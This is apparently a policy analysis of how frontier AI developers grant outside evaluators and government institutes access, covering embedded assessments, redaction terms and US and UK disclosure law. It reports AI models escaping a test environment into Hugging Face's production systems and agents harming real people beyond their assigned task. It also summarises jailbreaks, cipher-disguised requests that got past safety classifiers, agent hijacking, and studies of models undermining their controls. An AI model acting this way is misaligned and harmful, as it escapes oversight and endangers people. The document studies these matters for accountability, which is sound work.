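A developer wants to be able to stop access at any time, particularly if it suspects a leak, and to get its material back or have proof that the evaluator destroyed it. An evaluator can accept an immediate suspension for a security problem, but it needs to keep the right to publish what it had found by then and enough of its records to defend those findings later.

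The Frontier Risk Report had strong publication terms but a weak exit clause. Each company could withdraw, for any reason and without public notice, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR offered this to get companies to join an exercise with no established template, and it may have been a reasonable concession for a pilot. But a company could have read METR's private report about itself, disliked it and left without readers of the public report knowing. An agreement can fix this without exposing the developer's secrets. It can have the evaluator announce the engagement when it begins and, if either side ends it early, let the evaluator publish the date and who ended it.

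## Placing evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. METR reported a three-week trial at Anthropic in March 2026. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators ongoing access and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally, in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged employee-level access the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signaled general support, according to Charnock and colleagues' *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a detailed guide to designing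 these arrangements.

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the Accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's, because a developer could keep it by hiring a firm to test its models remotely.

### Why a visitor can see more than a remote tester

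Remote access depends on credentials that someone can steal. If a developer lets an outside team work with a model's internals from the team's own offices, it has to make those internals accessible over the internet. An attacker who gained that access might copy the weights, remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. The thief who took METR's access key in March could use it to run only public models, but a key to a model's internals would have been far more dangerous.

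An evaluator on the developer's premises works on a company laptop. The company logs what the evaluator opens, and staff can check any notes before the evaluator takes them out of the building. Patent litigation and bank supervision already use similar controls. In US patent cases, one side's experts read the other side's source code on secured computers in a law office. They may not take copies away, and someone logs every inspection. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems.

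Being on site also lets evaluators examine the systems the company actually uses. Whether a monitor catches a misbehaving AI agent depends on the agent's tasks and permissions and on the software around it. A developer could copy this setup for a remote evaluator, but the evaluator couldn't easily tell whether the copy was accurate, and it would soon be out of date.

The usual test of a finished model, shortly before release, misses these systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive and scheme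 against their developers, hopes to do more embedded work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the argument is sound, because nobody can find a fault in a company's internal controls by testing only the product.

A company laptop protects files, but an evaluator working on site still overhears conversations, sees projects outside the review, and learns how the company's engineers approach problems. On-site work therefore makes the weights harder to steal but the company's methods easier to learn and use elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods and seating evaluators away from unrelated work.

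### Seven design choices

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. The first is what to examine, and they would have evaluators start with the developer's own use of AI agents. Evaluators would check whether monitoring catches harmful behavior, whether anyone follows up on the alarms, whether agents can get around their restrictions, and whether models stay aligned (behave as their developers intend) from training onward. These are sensible priorities, since companies now give their strongest models important internal work. A narrower scope would be easier to staff, but it can mislead. An evaluator who may test only one monitor can report that it works well without learning how many agents it doesn't cover.

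Evaluators can gather information from infrastructure, people and documents, and check each source against the others. Under the paper's standard, they should see whatever the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. A developer could refuse a request only for a specific reason, which it would have to share with the evaluator. Informal conversation is probably the hardest source to replace remotely. These conversations are useful to evaluators but worrying to companies, because employees may mention concerns they have never raised with management.

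An assessment can last for a fixed period, for as long as the question takes to answer, or indefinitely. The paper favors a continuous presence because internal systems keep changing and someone has to check that fixes still work. It treats periodic reviews of flexible length as only a stopgap.

A developer that chooses the dates of periodic reviews can pick a quiet month and put things in order first. Reviews could instead follow a regular schedule, be triggered by events such as a serious incident, or take place unannounced at a time the evaluator picks. A permanent team makes surprise visits mostly unnecessary, but the paper still recommends targeted investigations after serious incidents and major changes. A permanent team could start these quickly because it would already know the systems and have signed the paperwork.

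The terms of an embedded assessment are much like those of any evaluation contract, but the risk of court-ordered disclosure grows with access, because evaluators who see more also hold more information. After a data breach at Capital One, a US bank, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, a developer can avoid this risk by refusing one. Charnock and colleagues think developers will largely have to accept the risk, because nobody would be reassured by an assessment that could never find anything embarrassing.

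Public disclosure could range from nothing, to confirmation that an assessment took place, to a summary or full account of the findings. The paper recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, with the supporting evidence, the main uncertainties and any advice the company has not yet followed. The developer could redact sensitive information on narrow grounds, and the evaluator would state whether the redactions were material to the conclusions. However, the paper also suggests that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before publication, and that option was the weak point of the Frontier Risk Report.

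Who hears about a serious problem may matter more than the public report, because a warning to the company's own directors needs no redactions. Charnock and colleagues want one senior employee to be formally accountable for reviewing the findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the developer would publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts. As the practice matures, evaluators would take the worst cases to a government agency if all other steps had failed.

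### What evaluators have seen so far

No engagement yet meets this standard in full, though Anthropic's current arrangement comes closest.

| Engagement | Evaluators | Time | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reported in March 2026 | One METR employee | Three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor internal agents | One narrow area |
| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site | Transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, answers from staff | No use of the model involved and no direct access to infrastructure data |
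| Anthropic, August 12 to October 29, 2026 | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people | Eleven weeks | Internal data on training and AI use, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| OpenAI, reported in October 2026 | One METR employee and one from Redwood Research | Three weeks | The internal system that monitors for misaligned behavior | One system |
| Anthropic, announced in October 2026 | Six METR employees | Ongoing | Nearly the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
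| OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Six people from Apollo Research | Four months | Training, tests and internal use of models, under agreed rules | Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot |
| OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | A team from Transluce | Six weeks | Internal alignment tests | One set of tests |

The two short reviews of monitoring systems, at Anthropic and OpenAI, both found previously unknown weaknesses. Each took one or two people three weeks, so a small team with a narrow question can be worth the effort for a company.

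The investigation at OpenAI shows that working on site doesn't guarantee deep access. METR and Redwood Research could ask how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the original one had limitations. But there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also could not query the model involved, as remote testers normally can, so they could not rerun the situation to test explanations of its behavior.

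Anthropic's October arrangement is much broader. The company gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to a Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. This is close to the parity that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has begun talks with Hugging Face. These evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well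 as access.

OpenAI chose more organizations and gave each a smaller assignment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI set rules for how assessors agree on scope, work in a secure on-site environment, talk to employees, settle disputes, disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

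Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend its six weeks judging how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo's team will ask whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

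By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to tell whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo had already insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency." Granting this right does not require a developer to reveal trade secrets, and any evaluator could ask for it.

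In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the four choices but argues that the program falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the program as carrying out the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz notes that the announcement does not mention the stronger pledge of September 12. The criticism seems fair, because employees are not limited to six weeks and one set of tests, though an evaluation within those limits may still be well worth doing.

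### METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed

The most ambitious embedded assessment so far examined how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, and how much of that speedup is due to AI. If AI systems can greatly speed up the development of new models, a company could have less time to notice and fix safety problems. Outsiders can measure only the models a company releases, so they can't answer these questions well.

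METR's team worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to METR's report, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic supplied metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used in each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. OpenAI would not give Redwood Research some of these kinds of information when Redwood reviewed the effects of the faulty grader. METR's access to the information did not mean it could publish it.

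Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks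 than other companies' are. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and again stressed its uncertainty.

Readers with only the benchmark analysis could reasonably doubt the headline conclusion, because the estimate can fall to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's confidence rests partly on other evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

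Mowshowitz infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it. Cotra's argument for publishing the evidence is strongest for this ambiguous material, because outside scientists might have proposed explanations that neither METR nor Anthropic had considered.

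### Which redaction terms applied

The terms printed on the report differ from those of the new arrangement with METR that Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier, on October 15. Work on the report had begun two months before that announcement and a month before Amodei's essay. The report's terms let Anthropic redact *any* non-public information. In return, METR could tell readers about the redactions, under its general terms of October 14. For the six embedded employees, Anthropic announced that it could require only narrow redactions.

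A narrower redaction right might not have preserved the evidence. Anthropic said its cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Much of the best evidence about how fast a company improves its models concerns computing power and training, which Anthropic considers commercially sensitive. Even a redaction right limited to a few subjects can therefore remove most of the evidence from a report on one of them.

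Besides providing substitutes for the figures it cuts, Anthropic could set a date for releasing the originals, since older training methods are worth less to rivals.

### Is METR a meaningful check on Anthropic?

Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, published *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argued that METR is not a meaningful check because it is not independent, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

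Gyges first challenges METR's independence by citing its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with a close personal relationship to the people being audited would have to step aside. Gyges also cites the valuable free model use that METR accepts, and its funding. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded the organization that METR grew out of. It also funded a RAND Corporation program that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR from the start but admits to having no proof.

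The best evidence of METR's independence is what it has published. In May, METR (2026) had already found that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The November estimate is weaker evidence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that it appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some investors may have liked the news that its models were improving twice as fast. The review that METR published the same day is more convincing because it included a finding that a company would not want before a stock offering. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

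These findings show that METR is willing to criticize Anthropic, but they can't show what it chose not to pursue. METR has admitted that its need for good relations with developers affected an earlier project. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. This would cost little compared with METR's budget and would give METR a much better answer to its critics.

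Gyges argues that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it, because METR has roughly 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. This seems right for continuous oversight of a whole company, and METR and Redwood's trouble reading six days' worth of material at OpenAI supports it. But the equivalent of two and a half people managed to study one well-chosen question in eleven weeks. Several organizations working side by side, as at OpenAI, could cover more, provided each gets enough access to reach a conclusion.

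The developer's power to withdraw access, which Gyges treats as the least of the problems, is arguably the worst, because neither more staff nor fewer social ties would fix it. METR's employees know that Anthropic can remove them. Apollo's experience at OpenAI suggests that a developer is more likely to reduce access gradually than to expel evaluators outright, and gradual reductions are harder for outsiders to notice. A contract could help by requiring the developer to announce any reduction in access.

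### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei's essay compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Their working conditions are similar, but their legal positions differ. Under 12 U.S.C. § 481, federal examiners can investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank doesn't choose the examiners and can't end an examination because it dislikes the findings. For a year after leaving the regulator, senior examiners also may not take paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues offer this restriction as a model for AI evaluators.

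The rule for US nuclear plants is even closer to what the AI companies have promised, except that it is mandatory. Under 10 C.F.R. § 50.70, a plant must give resident inspectors immediate access equivalent to that of its regular employees, subject to the usual identity and safety checks. It must also provide office space, and its employees may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. "Employee-like access" is thus an established legal standard in an industry with serious secrets to protect.

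Inspectors with legal authority can still work under negotiated limits. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work at agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities. The inspected country may send representatives with them, and the agency needs its consent to appoint each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets. AI developers could reasonably ask for similar limits without asking for the right to cancel an inspection.

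METR has more freedom to publish its findings than a bank examiner does. Examination reports are confidential, so the public normally doesn't learn what an examiner found at a particular bank. That is tolerable because the examiner's agency can order the bank to fix the problem. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and publication is its main source of influence. Redactions therefore reduce an AI evaluator's influence more than they would a regulator's, because a regulator can act on evidence that nobody else sees. Congress could still subpoena the evidence behind METR's report, as Mowshowitz wants it to.

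## Testing by government institutes

The US and British governments test frontier models before release, but they have far weaker powers than bank or nuclear regulators. The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It was founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed CAISI in June 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, its official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because President Trump signed an order in September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch. The British tester is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was founded in November 2023 and is part of a government department.

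Neither institute can make a developer hand over a model. Developers cooperate partly because they get free expert testing, and partly because officials have legal duties of secrecy that don't depend on the terms of a contract.

### The American agreements

CAISI's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding that sets a framework for access to major new models before and after their release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, which would mean a company could stop sending models without breaking a contract.

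On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated their existing agreements to reflect the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

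The legal form of a testing agreement affects what the government can keep secret. NIST called the 2024 documents memoranda of understanding (MOUs), but its 2026 announcement refers only to "agreements". A spokesperson said that the deals with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The other three are probably memoranda too, because NIST uses a different name for cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes a CRADA signed with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for testing AI while keeping the model or the test data confidential. NIST announced it in March 2026.

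Under its current instructions, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The second task is awkward for a tester, because a bad result for an American model could encourage another country to regulate it.

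### From delivery to repair

Developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. In joint work they described in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to training data and classifiers as well as models, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. Classifiers are filters that screen what users send to a model and what it sends back.

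Officials from other agencies can take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national-security experts. Their knowledge is probably the best reason to involve a government. A nonprofit can write difficult questions about hacking or weapons, but it can't easily learn which answers would help a real attacker, since much of that information is secret.

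The testers then report to the developer in private, which can help the developer fix flaws quickly. For example, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, let an attacker control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. CAISI got past OpenAI's AI-based protections by combining ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks the model into following the wrong instructions. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. CAISI reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

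This case was fairly easy because any company would want to stop outsiders from impersonating its customers, and the repair was quick. The institutes' work with Anthropic took longer. They attacked several successive versions of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and got around them by, among other methods, disguising a request in a cipher. They also found universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. Anthropic changed the design of the system as well as individual filters. Because the testers saw more than one version, they could also find weaknesses that remained after a repair, which they could not have done with a single test before launch.

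### Testing in classified settings

The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Officials may want to ask a model secret questions, such as how to exploit a weakness that only an intelligence agency knows about, and they can't send those questions to a developer's ordinary servers. Classified networks are normally cut off from the internet, so a copy of the model would have to run inside one. This protects the government's questions, but the weights may leave the developer's own systems, which most other forms of access avoid.

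CAISI leads only the unclassified evaluations. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The terms of access must suitably protect confidentiality, intellectual property and security, including against leaks by insiders. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

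Thirty days is about 21 business days, just above the 20 in the EU's code of practice. But the order makes 30 days the maximum and sets no minimum, so a developer could offer only a week.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the August 1 deadline, according to Semafor, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen it before the White House called them to a briefing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still had not published it as of September 10. The test questions need to be secret, but it is hard to see why the rules for joining a voluntary program must be secret too.

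The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal would add time and cost, but it would let independent experts check the NSA's work without making the tests public.

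Classification can also make it harder for developers to fix flaws. Under the order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and an engineer without a security clearance can't read a classified finding. OpenAI was able to fix ChatGPT Agent in a day because CAISI could explain exactly how the attack worked.

### What US law keeps secret

A developer that shares secrets with a federal agency risks their disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets, and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person.

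The Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food-stamp payments. Under the test that lower courts had used for decades, the figures counted as confidential only if their release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that requirement because the word "confidential" does not normally imply it. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

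A frontier developer's training methods easily meet this standard. The decision had a limited effect on voluntary testing, because the federal appeals court in Washington had applied a lenient test to voluntarily submitted information since 1992. The Supreme Court left open whether information can lose its protection if the government gives no assurance of privacy. A developer should therefore get that assurance in writing, even in a memorandum that is not otherwise binding.

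Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act, 18 U.S.C. 1905, forbids federal employees to disclose it without legal authority. The act covers trade secrets and other confidential business information that employees learn through their work, including from their own examinations. An employee who violates it must be fired and can be imprisoned for up to a year. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue under the act but can ask a court to stop an agency from making an unlawful disclosure.

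These protections are less certain for results that the government produces. If CAISI's staff find that a model can break into a certain kind of network, CAISI has not straightforwardly "obtained" that finding from the developer. Courts have generally refused to apply Exemption 4 to an agency's own analysis unless releasing it would reveal information a company supplied. The law on cooperative research, 15 U.S.C. 3710a, addresses this problem directly, but only for work under a CRADA.

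| | Memorandum of understanding | CRADA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Usually none | Generally an enforceable contract |
| Secrets the developer hands over | Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act protect them | The research law also bans their disclosure |
| Results the government's testers produce | Exemption 4 may not cover them | The agency can protect them for up to five years if they would have been confidential coming from the company |
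| Inventions by government staff | The company gets no automatic rights | The company can choose a license for an agreed field of use |

A developer with a memorandum can leave easily but gives up some secrecy for the results. An evaluator or journalist might prefer the memorandum, since the five-year protection under the other kind of agreement could keep a result hidden until long after the model is obsolete. FOIA Exemption 1 protects properly classified results under either agreement.

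None of these laws requires CAISI to hide its conclusions from everyone. A company can consent to publication, and the Freedom of Information Act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. A statement that a safeguard failed need not reveal how the developer built it.

### The British equivalents

UK AISI is part of a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to its records. Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but officials must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. The harm test resembles the American rule before *Argus Leader*. Section 41 gives a developer firmer protection. It exempts information from outside the government if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that someone could sue over. It has no separate public-interest test,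 although courts consider the public interest when they decide whether there was a breach. Like Exemption 4, section 41 does not cover results that UK AISI's own staff produce, because those do not come from outside the government. Other sections protect national security and information from the intelligence agencies.

Britain has no general equivalent of the US Trade Secrets Act. An official who leaked a training method could be fired, and the developer could sue for breach of confidence or under the 2018 trade-secret regulations. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes leaks a crime only on certain subjects, such as defense and intelligence. A developer probably cares more about an institute's security and track record than about the legal remedies available after a leak.

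### Forty evaluations and a handful of reports

In early December 2026, NIST's list of the center's publications included six reports that clearly gave results for named models. Five covered Chinese models: a group of DeepSeek models in 2025, then DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. The sixth, from December 2024, covered OpenAI's o1, which the center tested jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute also lists a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from November 2024.

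That makes seven reports, four of which had been published when NIST announced its total of more than 40 evaluations. By then, CAISI had published results for perhaps a tenth of its work, though this comparison is rough because one report can cover several models. The separate posts about security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and Claude add slightly to the published results.

Most of CAISI's public results come from open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download and CAISI can test without any agreement with the developer. The agreements were meant to give CAISI access to closed American models, but the list of reports contains no full evaluation of one after o1.

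In June 2026, the Trump administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican Senator Ted Budd objected in *CAISI Letter* (2026), asking the White House to let the center publish where possible because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. The center's reports on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all appeared after the reported pause, so ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) overstated the change when it said in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center had published almost nothing on American models since well before June.

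The center is also in a weak position to insist on publishing. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. In April its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, left after four days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. As of May, Congress had not passed any of the proposals to give the center a permanent legal basis, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

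In October, the White House was planning to bring in three of the center's senior officials, who would report to the White House's science and cybersecurity chiefs, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, but more influence inside the White House would do little to help outsiders learn whether a model passed.

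### What UK AISI has seen and published

UK AISI has told the public more about closed models. It found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI judged the model to be the world's best at individual hacking tasks. UK AISI also found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's safeguards after only six hours of expert work.

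Other findings help governments judge how long only a few companies' models will have a dangerous ability. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In a joint assessment, the institute and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Besides testing models, the institute has attacked the systems that frontier companies use to monitor AI internally.

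*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests. CEPA, a think tank, reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. These totals show that the institute finds real problems, but not how many of them developers fixed or how serious the unfixed ones were.

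In August 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed a serious safety failure in one of its hacking tests. AI agents had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their assigned task. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then tightened internet controls, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them. By October 1, it could resume most of its work. The incident is a good reason for an access agreement to cover how the tester contains the model, as well as how it guards the developer's secrets. Developers have had similar accidents, so it does little to favor their own tests over the institute's.

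### A month without new models

Access to new models stopped during that pause. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to UK AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get new models from either company. Even if Anthropic had submitted Mythos 5.1, the institute might not have been able to run its riskiest hacking tests on it.

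The Telegraph reported in October 2026 that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with UK AISI before release, but had since reversed that decision (Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, October 12, 2026). The request may also explain Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1.

Here another government interfered with voluntary access, apparently without a law or a formal order. The more usual worry is that a developer will withdraw access to avoid embarrassment. The British institute had done useful work for both companies and had good relations with them, but this did not protect its access. An agreement between a developer and a foreign institute should therefore specify what happens if the developer's own government objects. At a minimum, the developer could promise to announce when it withholds a model, so that the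 public does not assume the usual tests took place.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models among ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules. It stresses that UK AISI is not a regulator. The institute cannot require companies to let it test models before release, report incidents, or act when its conclusions differ from theirs. But the committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside Britain's legal reach. A British law might make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not stop the US government from telling an American company to refuse.

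### Were voluntary agreements the better choice?

*Transformer*, a newsletter about AI, argued against the present system just after GPT-5.5 came out. OpenAI was relying on safeguards to keep the model's hacking abilities away from ordinary users, and UK AISI had broken them in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak for hacking. But UK AISI could not properly test that version, and OpenAI released the model anyway. *Transformer* concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe, and that no company should make such a decision alone.

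The criticism is largely right. A failed test followed by an untested repair doesn't show whether the safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. OpenAI's fix may well have worked, and it had other defenses, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts. But UK AISI was the obvious organization to check the fix, since it had found the jailbreak, and a few more days of access might have been enough to do so.

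The best argument for voluntary agreements is that they gave the institutes access quickly. In late 2024, barely a year after they began, both institutes were testing unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Two years later, neither country has a law that gives its institute a right to such access, although the European Union has one that includes powers of access. If the institutes had waited for legislation, they might never have found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Voluntary terms may also have encouraged companies to share more. CEPA reports that UK AISI hired from leading AI companies, which helped those companies trust it. A developer facing an inspector with the power to block a release might have supplied only what the law required.

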